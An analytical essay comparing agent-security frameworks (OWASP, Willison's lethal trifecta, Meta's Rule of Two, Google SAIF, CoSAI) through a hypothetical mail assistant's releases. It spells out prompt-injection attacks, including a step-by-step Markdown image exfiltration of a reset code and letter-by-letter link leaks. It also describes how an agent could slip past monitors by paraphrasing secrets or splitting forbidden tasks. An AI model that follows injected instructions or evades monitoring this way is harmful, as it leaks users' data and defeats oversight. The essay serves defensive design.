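Accountability is hard to assign because several companies may be responsible for one agent. An employer might run an assistant that uses one company's model, another company's agent software and a third company's calendar tool. CoSAI wants the parties to agree on who is accountable for what before anyone selects a model or starts development. This agreement helps after an incident and also helps the companies decide where to put the controls. Without it, each company might assume that another was checking calendar invitations for hidden instructions.

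In *Implementing Secure AI Framework Controls in Google Cloud*, Google's advice to customers, Curry and Beanish separate the protections that Google supplies from those that customers should consider adding. They write that Google designs its agent-building platform with security in mind, but that the application developer is primarily responsible for getting the user's consent to actions. A business that adds an action to its agent therefore cannot assume that the platform will get the user's consent to it.

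Resilience requires a company to decide in advance how an agent should fail. CoSAI suggests the agent might halt, fall back to a limited set of predictable functions, or fail quickly to prevent further harm. For instance, if a mail assistant's policy engine stopped working, the assistant could keep summarising messages but stop sending them. CoSAI also asks companies to plan for parts of the system that keep running but behave wrongly or maliciously.

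Verification covers the supply chain, which includes the model, the tools, the training data and the developer's standing instructions to the model. CoSAI wants companies to check where each of these came from and whether anyone has tampered with it, and to keep checking that the running system is the one they approved. If a supplier rewrites a tool after a company has reviewed it, that review may no longer be much help in judging the risk.

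### How often a person should approve

CoSAI wants people to set the rules for an agent, including what data it may use and which actions it may never take, and to step in directly only for high-risk or unusual events. It argues against having people approve every action because constant requests slow agents down and tire reviewers, and approval becomes "security theater" when reviewers are too tired to do it properly. The mixed evidence on how carefully people review such requests gives this argument some support.

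The original Google paper is similar, since it requires confirmation only for critical or irreversible actions. The SAIF control in *Focus on Agents* is much stricter and calls for user approval of any action that changes the user's data or is taken on the user's behalf. Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment*, a short questionnaire for security staff, is less strict than that control. It accepts having a person either approve actions or supervise the agent as it works, and it recommends giving the user the final say on actions with serious consequences.

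Suppose an assistant offers to archive forty old newsletters. Archiving alters the user's data, so the SAIF control requires approval, though one click might cover the whole batch. The original paper would not require confirmation, because the user can easily undo the archiving. CoSAI would probably see no reason to interrupt the user. A company that said it followed "Google's approach" could therefore mean either the SAIF control or the original paper, and a reviewer would have to ask which.

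CoSAI's position has its own weakness, because a company that asks for approval less often has to be better at identifying the dangerous moments. CoSAI proposes to do this partly by monitoring agents for unusual behaviour and by using AI systems to watch other AI systems. Willison's doubts about unreliable models apply to this monitoring too. A fixed rule that requires approval before every large payment is easier to trust than a monitor that requires it only when a payment seems odd.

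### From SAIF's risk map to agent identity

In September 2025, OASIS Open announced that CoSAI would maintain and expand the risk map Google had donated (*Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to Coalition for Secure AI*, 2025). SAIF's version of the map identifies 15 risks, shows where each arises in an AI system and matches them with controls. It helps reviewers find safeguards once they know what might go wrong, but it does not determine how much risk is acceptable.

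SAIF's agent guidance also uses language close to OWASP's. Google warns that "excessive functionality or permissions" make rogue actions more likely and more damaging. A reviewer using SAIF would therefore still look for an unnecessary delete function or an account with more permissions than it needs, and would also ask Google's questions about the user's current request.

Google and CoSAI have since paid more attention to identity, meaning whose name and permissions an agent uses when it contacts another system. *Practical guidance on building with SAIF* (Curry and Chuvakin, 2026) strongly advises against giving agents service accounts with broad access. Like OWASP, it recommends that the agent use the user's identity and permissions with every tool.

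CoSAI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) goes further and recommends that each request carry two identities, the user's and the agent's. If an agent borrows the user's login, the logs may record the agent's actions as the user's. When a request carries both identities, the system receiving it can also give the agent fewer rights than the user has, as the mailbox example requires.

Most deployments have no way to trace a request from the user through each intermediate system to the final action, according to CoSAI's *After RSAC 2026, the MCP Security Question Everyone Kept Asking*. Ian Molloy of IBM, who helps lead CoSAI's work on agents, said in *Coalition for Secure AI Unveils New Agentic Identity and Security Research* (2026) that outcomes can be harmful even when credentials are correct.

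### CoSAI's closest approach to a threshold

The identity paper contains a rule with actual numbers. CoSAI imagines an agent that processes invoices and may make small payments by itself. The payment system accepts a request only if all of these conditions hold:

- The invoice agent is making the request on behalf of an accounts payable analyst.
- The amount is no more than 5,000.
- The supplier is on the approved list.
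- The risk score is below 70.

If a hostile invoice causes the agent to try to pay a stranger, the payment system blocks the payment because the stranger is not on the list. This works only if the agent cannot edit the list. In one of CoSAI's failure examples, an attacker uses an invoice agent with broad access to the financial systems to alter supplier records and start fraudulent payments. A payment limit must therefore be combined with restrictions on the agent's other tools. The numbers are only illustrative, since CoSAI gives no currency for the amount and no formula for the risk score.

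CoSAI also suggests marking an agent as "tainted" with sensitive data and barring it from external services while the mark remains. Google's email rule depends instead on whether the agent has read data from a suspicious source. Either restriction can therefore apply without the other. For example, an agent that had read a salary file but no hostile text would face only CoSAI's.

For deciding which controls an agent needs, CoSAI sorts uses by the agent's capability and the sensitivity of what it can reach:

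| Capability | Risk | CoSAI's example | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Answering common questions from public information | Registration, narrow access and basic logs |
| High | Low | Automating internal work with low-impact data | Short-lived, narrow access and detection of unusual use |
| Low | High | Reading sensitive data without changing it | Access for one task at a time, strict limits on data, and checks on the system running the agent |
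| High | High | Making payments, administering systems or processing personal data | CoSAI's full set of identity controls, including continuous checks and human involvement |

CoSAI says agents should move to stricter controls as they evolve or their access expands. This comes close to a test for new features. A simple assistant that only reads private mail would probably count as low capability and high risk. If the developer let it plan several steps and send messages, it would probably move to the bottom row, and the developer would have to add human involvement.

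CoSAI's scale of autonomy runs from L0, for fixed scripts, to L5, for open-ended agents with broad authority. It differs from the scale Staufer and colleagues used. Agents at L3 or above count as highly capable. CoSAI's example of L3 is the invoice agent, which plans several steps within one area of work and has someone reviewing it.

The table becomes less useful once an agent is in the bottom row. A company could give such an agent a payment tool or remove the review step, and the agent would stay in the same row even though either change could matter a great deal. The table also depends on people agreeing about what counts as high risk, and two reviewers might disagree about whether an ordinary person's mailbox does.

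### Watching an agent and controlling it

The other CoSAI paper from March 2026 tests human oversight on a fictional incident based on real practice. An outage at 2 a.m. triggers an on-call agent, which reads the logs, opens a chat channel and finds the faulty code. It has a second agent write a fix, and a third agent finds the people responsible for the code. Ten minutes after the alert, a human engineer checks their phone and finds the fix waiting for approval.

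CoSAI argues that being able to read the agents' whole conversation doesn't give people control over what the agents do, although the story first presents it as good oversight. A tired engineer who skims the chat may miss a flaw buried in the code. If the lead agent has also divided the work among several hidden channels, the engineer may see only the summary that agent posts.

CoSAI puts a firm barrier at the point where code enters the live system. The coding agent may propose a change but cannot approve or install it, and it has no direct access to the live system. Automatic tests must run before the engineer reviews the change. This review is a single, well-placed human intervention, but its value depends on the engineer's attention. CoSAI lists the design of approval screens that discourage rubber-stamping as an open research problem.

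The paper also describes some limits of observability. No industry standard exists for recording an agent's reasoning or changes to its memory, so two companies could both claim to log an agent's planning and keep very different records. A theft may also go unnoticed even when the log is complete. An agent can leak a secret by paraphrasing it, which defeats software that searches for the original words. It can also split a forbidden job into small tasks that each look harmless, and a monitor would have to connect them to see the purpose.

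### Thresholds or directions

Google's principles set a general direction but leave each company to decide how strictly to apply them. The $100 and $500 limits are examples of possible rules, but Google does not recommend them for every agent. Its examples of critical actions help with obvious cases such as mass deletion, but they do not settle whether sending one email is critical, a question that comes up with many assistant features.

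The SAIF questionnaire looks more like a test because it has seven yes-or-no questions. They ask whether the agent has the following:

- its own identity with narrow access
- a clear record of its actions
- human oversight
- a model with built-in defences
- rules that restrict its tools
- screening of inputs and outputs
- testing against prompt injection

Google suggests a remedy for each "no", but it sets no passing score and describes the exercise as a way to start conversations. The questions also concern the safeguards an agent has, not what a feature adds. A well-protected mail reader might get seven yeses both before and after the developer added a tool for sending mail.

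The line at L3 in CoSAI's table is the closest that either Google or CoSAI comes to a general threshold. Even so, CoSAI leaves companies to define high risk and to choose the thresholds that trigger human review. This is reasonable for security guidance, since a bank and a hobbyist can tolerate different losses, but it also lets a company satisfy the principles by setting lenient limits.

A reviewer could build a firmer test from the action labels that Google wants for observability, although Google does not propose this use. The reviewer would compare the labels before and after the launch, and flag a feature if it gave the agent its first action that changes something or its first access to sensitive data. Two reviewers should usually agree, because they would be reading the same list of tools. This test would flag an email-sending tool added to a mail summariser, but not a second source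 of weather forecasts. It would also fail to flag web search, which lets strangers put text in front of the model even though it changes nothing and may touch no private data.

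## The combination test: private data, untrusted content and an outbound channel

Web search becomes much more dangerous if the assistant can also read the user's files, because a hostile web page could contain instructions to copy a password from a file into the next web address the assistant requests. Willison's lethal trifecta and Meta's Rule of Two are combination tests, which flag an agent that has certain capabilities together, whether or not its task needs each of them.

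### Willison's argument

In June 2025 Willison argued that if an agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and an outbound channel, an attacker can easily trick it into handing over the data. Untrusted content includes any text or image that an attacker could get into the model's input.

The argument starts from prompt injection, which exploits the same readiness to follow instructions that makes models useful. Willison doesn't claim that every attack succeeds, since a model's behaviour varies between runs and developers can make success less likely.

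Lowering the odds that each attack succeeds gives little protection against someone who keeps trying. Suppose a filter stops 95% of hostile messages and each attempt is independent. An attacker then has a better-than-even chance of getting at least one message through in 14 attempts. With a 99% filter, that takes 69 attempts, which is still trivial for a program that sends email. Willison took the name "prompt injection" from SQL injection, an older attack in which a web form passes commands to a database. In *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup* (2025), he said that if defences against SQL injection had worked only 99% of the time, thieves would have emptied everyone's bank accounts decades ago.

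Experiments support him on persistence. In the public contest behind *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), impersonating the user or someone in authority worked in 3.4% of more than 111,000 attempts. At that rate, 20 independent attempts would give an attacker about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent. Some messages will never work however often the attacker sends them, but attackers also learn from their failures.

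*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and 12 colleagues, measured how much that learning helps attackers (reviewed in Willison, 2025, *New prompt injection papers*). The team tested 12 published defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero, against attacks that adapted to each defence. Against most of them, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. The most resistant defence had stopped all the fixed attacks but let through 71% of the adaptive ones. Human contestants, competing for $20,000 in prizes, beat all 12 defences.

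The Economist proposed a different response in September 2025. It suggested that AI developers allow for unreliable parts, as Victorian engineers did when they overbuilt bridges because they could not trust their iron. Willison (2025) mostly agreed, but not about security, because an attacker, unlike unreliable iron, will look for the 1% of cases that fail.

Willison concludes that the only reliable defence is to remove one of the three elements. Filters may still protect many users from clumsy attacks, but a reviewer can't count a filter as removing an element. In August 2026 Anthropic reported much better results for the automated review in its coding agent. Willison said he would love to believe them, but he still wanted to keep dangerous data and tools out of agents' reach.

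OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) takes a similar view of filters. It says that well-developed attacks now resemble ordinary workplace messages, so a filter has to detect a lie, often without the context it needs. OpenAI says its safety training defeats most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT, but it also designs the product to limit the damage when one succeeds. OpenAI looks for the combination of a "source", through which an attacker can influence the agent, and a "sink", an action that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. This two-part test covers harmful actions as well as leaks.

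### Which element to remove

Removing any of the three elements stops the theft, but each removal limits the assistant in a different way. OpenAI's Atlas browser has a "logged out mode", in which the agent works without the user's credentials. This is fine for comparing hotels but not for managing a mailbox, which requires logging in.

Untrusted content is hard to remove. The makers of Cursor, a coding tool, have advised users to connect it only to sources of trusted content. Willison considers that difficult because attackers have many ways to get text into a support ticket, a document or a web page. A mail assistant that read only messages from known senders would also miss much of what its user wanted summarised.

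That leaves the outbound channel, which Willison (2026) calls "by far the easiest" element to restrict without making the system much less useful. An assistant with no way to send data out can still read everything and answer questions about it. Finding every channel is difficult, however. A developer may block most image addresses but approve a domain that forwards requests to any other site. Anthropic tried to stop Claude from putting stolen text into web addresses by letting it open only those that had already appeared in the conversation or in search results. A researcher still found a way to leak data one letter at a time through a series of links.

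### Lockdown Mode

ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode is built around removing the outbound channel. OpenAI announced it for organisations in February (*Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, 2026) and began extending it to personal accounts in June. It is optional, and OpenAI says most users don't need it.

With the mode on, ChatGPT browses only cached copies of web pages. A hostile page can still contain instructions to request an address that includes the user's secrets, but no live request leaves OpenAI's network, so the attacker's server receives nothing. ChatGPT also stops fetching images from the web and downloading files for analysis. Agent mode and deep research are off, and the user cannot give network access to code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace. Ordinary software enforces these limits, so a persuasive message to the model can't override them.

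OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* help page acknowledges that hostile text can still reach the model through a cached page or an uploaded file and make its answer wrong. The mode does not restrict network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It also does not automatically switch off connected apps in organisation-managed workspaces, where administrators have to choose which apps to allow.

OpenAI advises those administrators to avoid any action that writes to an app, even a trusted one, unless they can confirm that an attacker won't see the result. By this standard, adding a comment to a shared document is an outbound channel if an outsider can open the document. OpenAI does not guarantee that the mode will prevent every leak, and warns of "unforeseen combinations of capabilities".

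Willison thought the mode looked really good, mainly because its limits do not depend on an AI model's judgement. He also inferred from it that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined attacker. Losing agent mode and deep research is a bigger sacrifice than "easiest" might suggest, because they are among the reasons people want an agent. Cutting the outbound channel takes little away from an assistant that reads and answers, but an assistant meant to send things can't do its job without one.

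### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta published the Rule of Two in October 2025 for developers who face that problem. It borrowed the structure from Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, a 2019 rule for ordinary browser code. Chromium's programmers may combine at most two of the following: untrustworthy input, a programming language that allows memory errors, and high privilege. Willison (2025) had already noted in August that Chromium's rule resembles his trifecta.

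Chrome's security team will generally not approve a new feature that combines all three, so the browser rule already works as a launch test. But browser programmers have an option that agent developers lack. They can rewrite risky code in a safer language, whereas nobody can yet supply a model that is immune to prompt injection. Meta therefore takes the model's weakness for granted and counts the powers around it. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

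- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something, such as deleting a file or editing a setting. A session lasts as long as the model keeps working from the same accumulated text, and a new one starts with that text cleared. An agent that needs all three properties within one session should not run on its own. Meta requires that it be supervised, through human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

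An agent can sometimes change which two properties it has partway through. In Meta's example, the agent first browses the internet without access to private data, then gains access to internal systems and loses the ability to communicate. The switch has to be one-way because the model may afterwards have read both a hostile web page and a company secret, and restoring communication would let the page's author collect the secret.

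Meta describes three hypothetical agents, each with a different property restricted:

| Agent | What it needs | What Meta restricts | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | Web pages and the user's private details | Actions and communication | The user confirms every booking or payment, and the agent opens only addresses from trusted sources, never ones it has composed |
| Web research assistant | Web pages, online forms and requests to any address | Private data | The browser runs in isolation without the user's logins, and the agent gets little private information beyond the user's request |
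| Internal coder | Live company systems and the power to change them | Untrusted content | Software filters material by who wrote it, and people review anything it blocks by mistake |

Meta counts the travel assistant as having only two properties, even though it still has a payment tool, because the user must confirm each payment. Allowing such controls makes the rule more flexible than deleting a capability, but the result then depends on how well the control works. A security researcher who annotated Meta's post liked the limits on web addresses but doubted the coding agent's filter, because most code changes carry no signature proving who wrote them.

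Starting a new session doesn't help if planted text survives in the agent's memory. Systems with memory "can't forget attacks", according to a passage Willison (2025) posted shortly before Meta's rule appeared. A developer who relies on fresh sessions should therefore treat any notes the agent saved after reading outside text as untrusted.

### What "change state" adds

Suppose an assistant reads incoming documents and can read and delete files on the user's private drive, but cannot send anything out. It passes Willison's test because nobody can steal the files, but a hostile document could still make it delete them. Under Meta's rule, the assistant has all three properties and needs supervision.

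Willison had already said that his trifecta covers only theft, and that agents able to do other damage have "a whole other set of problems". He welcomed Meta's addition as a neat solution. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) similarly divides the harm in two, arguing that a harmful injection must either move private data to an unauthorised destination or trigger a capability outside the agent's grant. Meta's property is wider than the second kind of harm, because it also covers an agent that misuses a capability its developer granted on purpose, like the delete tool.

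The drawback is that almost everything a useful assistant does changes some state, including labelling an email or saving a draft. Meta sets no minimum size for a change, so a strict reviewer could demand supervision for both, and users would soon be approving trivial actions without reading them. The annotating researcher guessed that the property doesn't include changes to the agent's own memory, but thought it would need to as more agents keep notes.

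### Why Meta dropped the word "safe"

Meta's original diagram labelled every combination of two properties "Safe". Willison liked the rule a lot but soon added an objection to his review. He wrote that "safe" was wrong for an agent that reads untrusted input and can change state, because it may do harm even if it has no private data. For example, a hostile comment might cause an agent that runs a company's public social media account to publish something defamatory. Willison also recognised that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

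Meta changed the label to "lower risk". Mick Ayzenberg, a Meta security researcher, explained that access to any sensitive system counts, even if the system holds no private data. An agent without that access may write to and communicate with only systems that don't matter to its user's security, such as ones in an isolated test environment. On this reading, the company's social media account is a sensitive system, so the posting agent has all three properties.

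Ayzenberg's answer preserves the rule but changes how it works. If an action can do serious harm, the system it affects is sensitive almost by definition. Any agent that reads untrusted text and can take such an action therefore has all three properties, so in practice the rule requires supervising every such agent. This is close to the position Willison had preferred to Google's, that untrusted text must never be able to trigger a consequential action. Ayzenberg's answer also requires a reviewer to decide which systems are sensitive, and people can disagree about that.

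Meta acknowledges other limits. The rule does not address an agent's ordinary mistakes, hallucinations or excessive privileges, or misinformation in its answers. A design that satisfies the rule can still fail if the user confirms a warning without reading it. Some agents can't follow the rule at all, such as one that works in the background with nobody available to approve its actions. Meta is researching whether other AI systems could supervise those agents, but this would bring back the unreliable judgement that the rule was meant to avoid.

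Meta also presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege, and each can catch problems that the other misses. An agent that reads only trusted company records may have just two of the properties and pass Meta's rule, but it would fail OWASP's test if its account could delete every record when its task only requires reading them.

### Working from a feature list

The best argument for the combination test is that a reviewer can apply it without knowing what the assistant is for, which avoids the trouble OWASP's test has with general assistants. The product's description does not change whether the assistant can read private files, take in a stranger's text or request a web address, so the company cannot make the combination acceptable by announcing a broader task.

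The reviewer lists which of the three elements each tool supplies and compares the full set before and after the launch. An assistant that can read only notes its user wrote and has no internet connection has just one element, private data. If the company adds live web search, the assistant gains both untrusted content and an outbound channel, since a search can send stolen text to a site. The reviewer flags the search tool even though it only retrieves information. A tool that changes the font in the notes adds none of the elements, so the reviewer doesn't need to flag it.

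Some of this sorting is easy from tool names and descriptions. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), a proposed system for restricting agents, treats an email assistant's tools for fetching contacts and drafts as trusted, because the mail program manages that data. It treats the tools for reading messages and attachments as untrusted, because strangers can write the contents. Meta suggests that tools could declare their own properties, so that software could allow an action, block it or ask for approval according to the developer's policy.

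A tool list can still be misleading. The annotating researcher called it "the BIG problem" that an inbox mixes spam with private mail. A single tool for reading the inbox supplies both private data and untrusted content, and a developer who wants to keep only one of them has to separate the messages somehow. An outbound channel can also have a harmless name, such as "update ticket" when the customer can read the ticket. Images can leak data too, so besides the tools' names, the reviewer needs to know how the app displays the model's answers and who can see the results of each action.

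Researchers also disagree about how many of these elements should make a system count as high risk. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) would apply that label to any system that mixes untrusted content with instructions and private data, unless it has strong controls on where content comes from and what the system may do. It doesn't require an outbound channel. That is a sensible precaution because developers easily overlook such channels, but it would flag even a mail summariser that has no way to send data out.

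*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) proposes a more precise alternative to removing a capability. Software would mark sensitive data when the agent reads it, then block any tool call that would send marked data to an unauthorised destination. The assistant could still answer the landlord by email, but it couldn't send a stranger the contents of a salary file. This would preserve much more of the product than Lockdown Mode does, but it would be harder to build because the software has to track the data even after the model has summarised or reworded it.

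The combination test is most useful when a new feature completes the set of three elements. It is much less useful after that, because adding more features doesn't change the result. For example, if the company gave the assistant a tool for reading medical records, the result would stay the same even though an attacker could now steal far more sensitive data.

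## Where the tests agree and part: one mail assistant judged by each

Once an assistant has all three elements of the trifecta, Willison's test gives the same result whatever the developer adds, but OWASP's result can still change with each new tool or removed confirmation step. This is because the tests have different logical forms. The effects are easiest to see by applying all of the tests to one mail assistant as its developer changes it.

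### The tests in compact form

Under OWASP's test, an agent has excessive agency if the developer has granted it anything its task doesn't need, such as an extra tool function or an extra right on an account its tools use. It also has excessive agency if it can take a high-impact action without independent approval, even when the developer has granted it exactly what the task needs.

The trifecta has three yes-or-no conditions: the agent can reach private data, untrusted content can reach the agent, and the agent has an outbound channel. Willison flags only agents that meet all three.

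Like the trifecta, Meta's Rule of Two flags one of eight possible sets of answers, but two of its properties are wider. Sensitive access includes more than private data, and an agent can meet the other property by changing state as well as by communicating externally. An unsupervised agent that has the whole trifecta within one session therefore always breaks Meta's rule, but an agent can also break the rule without being able to send anything out.

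Google and CoSAI instead list properties that a system must have to pass, such as a known human controller, limited powers and a record of its actions.

These forms determine how a company can clear a finding. Willison's test requires it to remove an element. OWASP's test lets it remove the surplus power, add the missing approval, or redefine the task so that N grows. If Google's principles require a log that doesn't exist, the company can add the log without changing the agent's powers. A launch that adds both a new power and new controls can therefore do better on Google's principles and worse on Willison's test.

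### Five releases of one assistant

Suppose a company offers an assistant that reads its user's mailbox. In every release, the mailbox contains private data and, because strangers can write to the user, untrusted content. Each assistant belongs to one user, and the company keeps good logs throughout.

In release 1, the assistant can only search and read mail, through a read-only account. The app shows the assistant's summaries as plain text without clickable links, because clicking a link can leak data. In release 2, the app displays formatted summaries and fetches any remote images they refer to.

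The company turns the images off again before release 3. It then adds a tool for sending replies and announces that the assistant can answer mail. The user must approve each reply on a screen that the model does not control. In release 4, the company drops the approval step. In release 5, it removes the sending tool but lets the assistant delete files from the user's private drive without asking.

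| Release | OWASP's excessive agency | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two | Google and CoSAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Summarises mail as plain text | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes if the required controls are in place |
| 2. Summaries load remote images | Passes, but fails OWASP's separate entry on output handling | Flagged | Flagged | Fails Google's requirement to check image addresses |
| 3. Sends replies after approval | Passes | Flagged | Passes | Passes if the required controls are in place |
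| 4. Sends replies without approval | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged | Fails SAIF's control, while Google's original paper leaves it open |
| 5. Cannot send, but deletes files without asking | Flagged | Passes | Flagged | Fails if the assistant can delete large amounts of data |

The tests give the same result for release 1, apart from the conditions in the last column. If the company stopped keeping logs, the assistant would fail Google's principles but still pass the other tests, because its powers would be the same. The results in the last column also depend on the weaker reading of human control, in which the software records where each piece of text came from. On the literal reading, every release fails.

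Release 1 can still cause harm. A hostile email might lead the model to tell the user that their bank has frozen their account, and to give them the attacker's phone number. Meta's rule does not cover misleading answers like this.

### Remote images: a new channel without a new tool

Release 2 gives the model no new function to call. What changes is the app's treatment of the model's answer. Many chat apps accept Markdown, a simple notation in which a line of text can stand for an image by giving its web address. When the app finds such a line, it requests the image from that address. An attacker can use this to steal mail:

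1. The attacker sends the user an email with hidden instructions to find a password-reset code and add it to the end of an image address.
2. The user asks for a summary. The model writes one and includes an image whose address is on the attacker's server and ends with the code.
3. The app requests the image so that it can display the summary.
4. The attacker's server records the requested address, including the code.

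Ordinary mail programs load remote images too, but the sender sets the image's address before anyone opens the message, so the request reveals little more than that someone opened it. In release 2, the model composes the address after it has read the mailbox.

The user is unlikely to notice. *Data exfiltration via Markdown image tags*, an account of the attack by the software vendor Archestra, suggests the image could pass for a logo at the top of a report or a "powered by" badge. Archestra describes the chat interface itself as the trifecta's outbound channel, so the attacker doesn't need a tool for sending email.

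Willison (2024) identified this combination a year before he named the trifecta. He wrote that a chat interface has an exfiltration vulnerability if it handles private and untrusted data and also supports Markdown images. He was discussing Copilot Chat, GitHub's coding assistant, and GitHub fixed the problem by disabling images from untrusted domains. The same fix would return the mail assistant to roughly where it was in release 1, as long as no trusted domain passes requests on to other sites.

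OWASP's test for excessive agency misses the problem because it applies to the tools an agent can call. A reviewer could stretch the test by counting the ability to cause a web request as a granted power and objecting that a summary doesn't need it. But OWASP explicitly distinguishes excessive agency from the failure to check a model's output, so another reviewer could reasonably refuse to count that ability.

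The output-handling entry covers the gap, and has done so explicitly since the 2026 edition. A careful reader could already have applied the earlier version, OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, because the part of the app that displays images receives the model's output. *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a guide to the list by the security training company HackerDNA, notes that automatically fetching Markdown images turns a displayed answer into a way to send data out.

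The theft also falls under other entries in the 2026 list. Prompt injection covers how the attacker takes control, and sensitive information disclosure covers the result. Respan (2026), which sells tools for testing agents, says the disclosure entry covers many places where data can leak, of which the final answer is only one. Only the output-handling entry points to the faulty part of the product, the code that displays the summary.

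That entry fell from fifth place to tenth in 2026. HackerDNA says it dropped because the problem is well understood and directly fixable, and does not think the risk shrank. Still, a company that checked only the top few entries could approve release 2.

A reviewer applying Google's principles would catch the problem only if they also used the rest of the paper. Díaz, Kern and Olive ask how an app checks addresses in the agent's output before displaying them. The policy engine they recommend would not detect this theft if it monitored only tool calls, because the app requests the image after the model has finished its answer. Their rule about external email would not apply, since nobody sends an email.

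### Sending replies with and without approval

Release 3 passes OWASP's test because the assistant's task now includes answering mail and a person approves every reply. That approval also counts as supervision under Meta's rule. The trifecta, taken literally, has no exception for approval, and the assistant can still read private data and untrusted content and send mail.

The disagreement is about whether approval closes the outbound channel. It does if the user notices everything that should not leave. In OWASP's mailbox example, the stolen mail goes to an unfamiliar address, which is an obvious warning. A more careful attacker could pose as a customer and ask an ordinary question, with hidden instructions to include confidential prices in the answer. The reply would then go to the person the user expects, and the user would have to spot the prices in the text. Willison's verdict is useful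 because it shows that the theft is still possible and now depends on the user's attention.

Release 4 removes the click that release 3 required from the user before sending a reply. OWASP's result changes because sending mail is a high-impact action on Citadelo's list, and because OWASP recommends manual review to fix excessive autonomy in its mailbox example. Meta's result changes because nobody supervises the assistant any more. The trifecta gives the same result for both releases, so a reviewer who relied on it alone would miss that the user no longer sees replies before they are sent.

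Google's answer depends on which document the reviewer uses. SAIF's control requires approval for any action taken on the user's behalf, so release 4 fails. Díaz, Kern and Olive require confirmation only for critical or irreversible actions. Sending an email seems to qualify, because it can't be reliably recalled, but their examples are much larger, such as a significant payment. CoSAI's table of uses would probably call for human involvement, though not necessarily for every message.

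Meta's post works through nearly the same product, a hypothetical "Email-Bot" that reads a user's inbox and sends replies. It offers several ways to bring such an agent within the rule:

- The agent reads mail only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends.
- The agent has no access to sensitive data or systems, for instance because it runs in a test environment.
- The agent sends mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft.

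For release 4, the test environment doesn't help because the user wants the assistant to work on real mail. Limiting it to friends' messages would exclude most of the inbox, and an attacker who had taken over a friend's account could still send it malicious messages. Letting it send automatically only to trusted recipients is more promising because an outside attacker could no longer receive the stolen mail directly.

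However, in one attack Meta describes, a hijacked Email-Bot sends the user's friends phishing messages, which try to trick people into giving up passwords or money. Those friends would probably be on the list of trusted recipients, so the list protects the mailbox better than it protects the people the user writes to. Requiring the user to approve each draft protects both, as long as the user reads the drafts.

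### Deleting files without sending anything

In release 5 the assistant cannot move data out, so it passes Willison's test. A hostile email could still make it delete the user's tax records. Meta's rule flags the release because deletion changes state, and Google's paper lists deleting large amounts of data as an action that needs confirmation.

OWASP's test also flags it, because deleting files is surplus functionality for a mail assistant. The company could reply that the assistant now tidies the user's drive as well, which would add deletion to N. But the assistant would still delete files without confirmation, which OWASP gives as an example of excessive autonomy. Redefining the task would therefore not clear this finding, although it could clear the one for the sending tool in release 3.

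OWASP's finding also covers accidents. Asked to delete old drafts, the assistant might mistake the final version of a contract for a draft and delete it. Meta's rule requires supervision here only because the assistant reads mail from strangers. If the assistant read only the user's own notes, Meta's rule would allow unsupervised deletion, even though the same accident could happen.

### Neither test implies the other

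Releases 3 and 5 suggest that surplus powers and the trifecta are separate problems. Two more examples show this however a reviewer classifies sending or deletion.

The first assistant arranges meetings for an executive. It reads requests from outsiders, checks the executive's calendar and replies with a time. It has to know what each meeting is about, because it may propose moving a less important one. Its accounts allow it only to read requests, read this one calendar and send replies. G equals N, so it has no surplus functionality or permissions to remove. If the executive approves each reply, the assistant passes all of OWASP's test.

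The assistant also has the complete trifecta, because it reads meeting requests, has access to the executive's calendar and sends replies. A request could contain hidden instructions to list everyone the executive is seeing that week. The company cannot remove any of these three elements without ending the service.

The other example is an agent that writes a monthly stock report from a warehouse's own records. It reads no untrusted content, because only the company's staff can enter data, and it has no outbound channel. Its account can delete records, although the report only requires reading them, which is excessive agency by OWASP's definition. The danger is that the agent misunderstands a request to "clear last month's figures" and erases them from the database.

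An agent can also have both problems, like the summariser in OWASP's mailbox example, which has a sending function it doesn't need, or neither, like release 1. Since all four combinations are possible, a reviewer cannot infer one result from the other.

HackerDNA reports that OWASP's 2026 list cites Willison's trifecta as a check to run before deployment, so a company that follows the whole list would apply both tests. One that follows only the excessive agency entry could miss the meeting assistant's trifecta. HackerDNA's own description of the outbound element includes displaying fetched resources, so a reviewer who ran the trifecta check would catch release 2 even without reading the output-handling entry.

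### Where the tests recommend the same change

Although the tests can disagree about a product, they often lead to the same fix. Removing the sending tool from a mail summariser reduces its functionality in OWASP's terms and closes an outbound channel in Willison's. The table applies each test to some common changes.

| Change to the product | OWASP | Google and CoSAI | Willison | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
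| Remove the sending tool | Less functionality | More limited powers | Closes an outbound channel | Removes a way to communicate externally |
| Make the mail account read-only | Fewer permissions | More limited powers | Closes an outbound channel | Removes ways to communicate and change state |
| Have the user approve each reply | Less autonomy | Human control | No counterpart | Supervision |
| Block remote images | Output handling, a separate entry | Safe display of answers | Closes an outbound channel | Removes a way to communicate externally |
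| Read mail only from trusted senders | No counterpart in excessive agency | No direct counterpart | Reduces or removes untrusted content | Reduces or removes untrusted input |
| Check each action against fixed rules | Complete mediation | Policy engine | Counts only if it closes a channel | Counts if it validates actions reliably |
| Log every action | Limits damage only | Observability | No counterpart | No counterpart |

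The same button in the product can provide both OWASP's approval step and Meta's supervision. OWASP requires approval for any high-impact action, even if the agent never reads anything from outside, while Meta requires supervision when an agent has all three properties, even if the action is small. OWASP's entry specifically requires a person to give approval, but Meta also accepts other reliable means of validation, which could include fixed rules.

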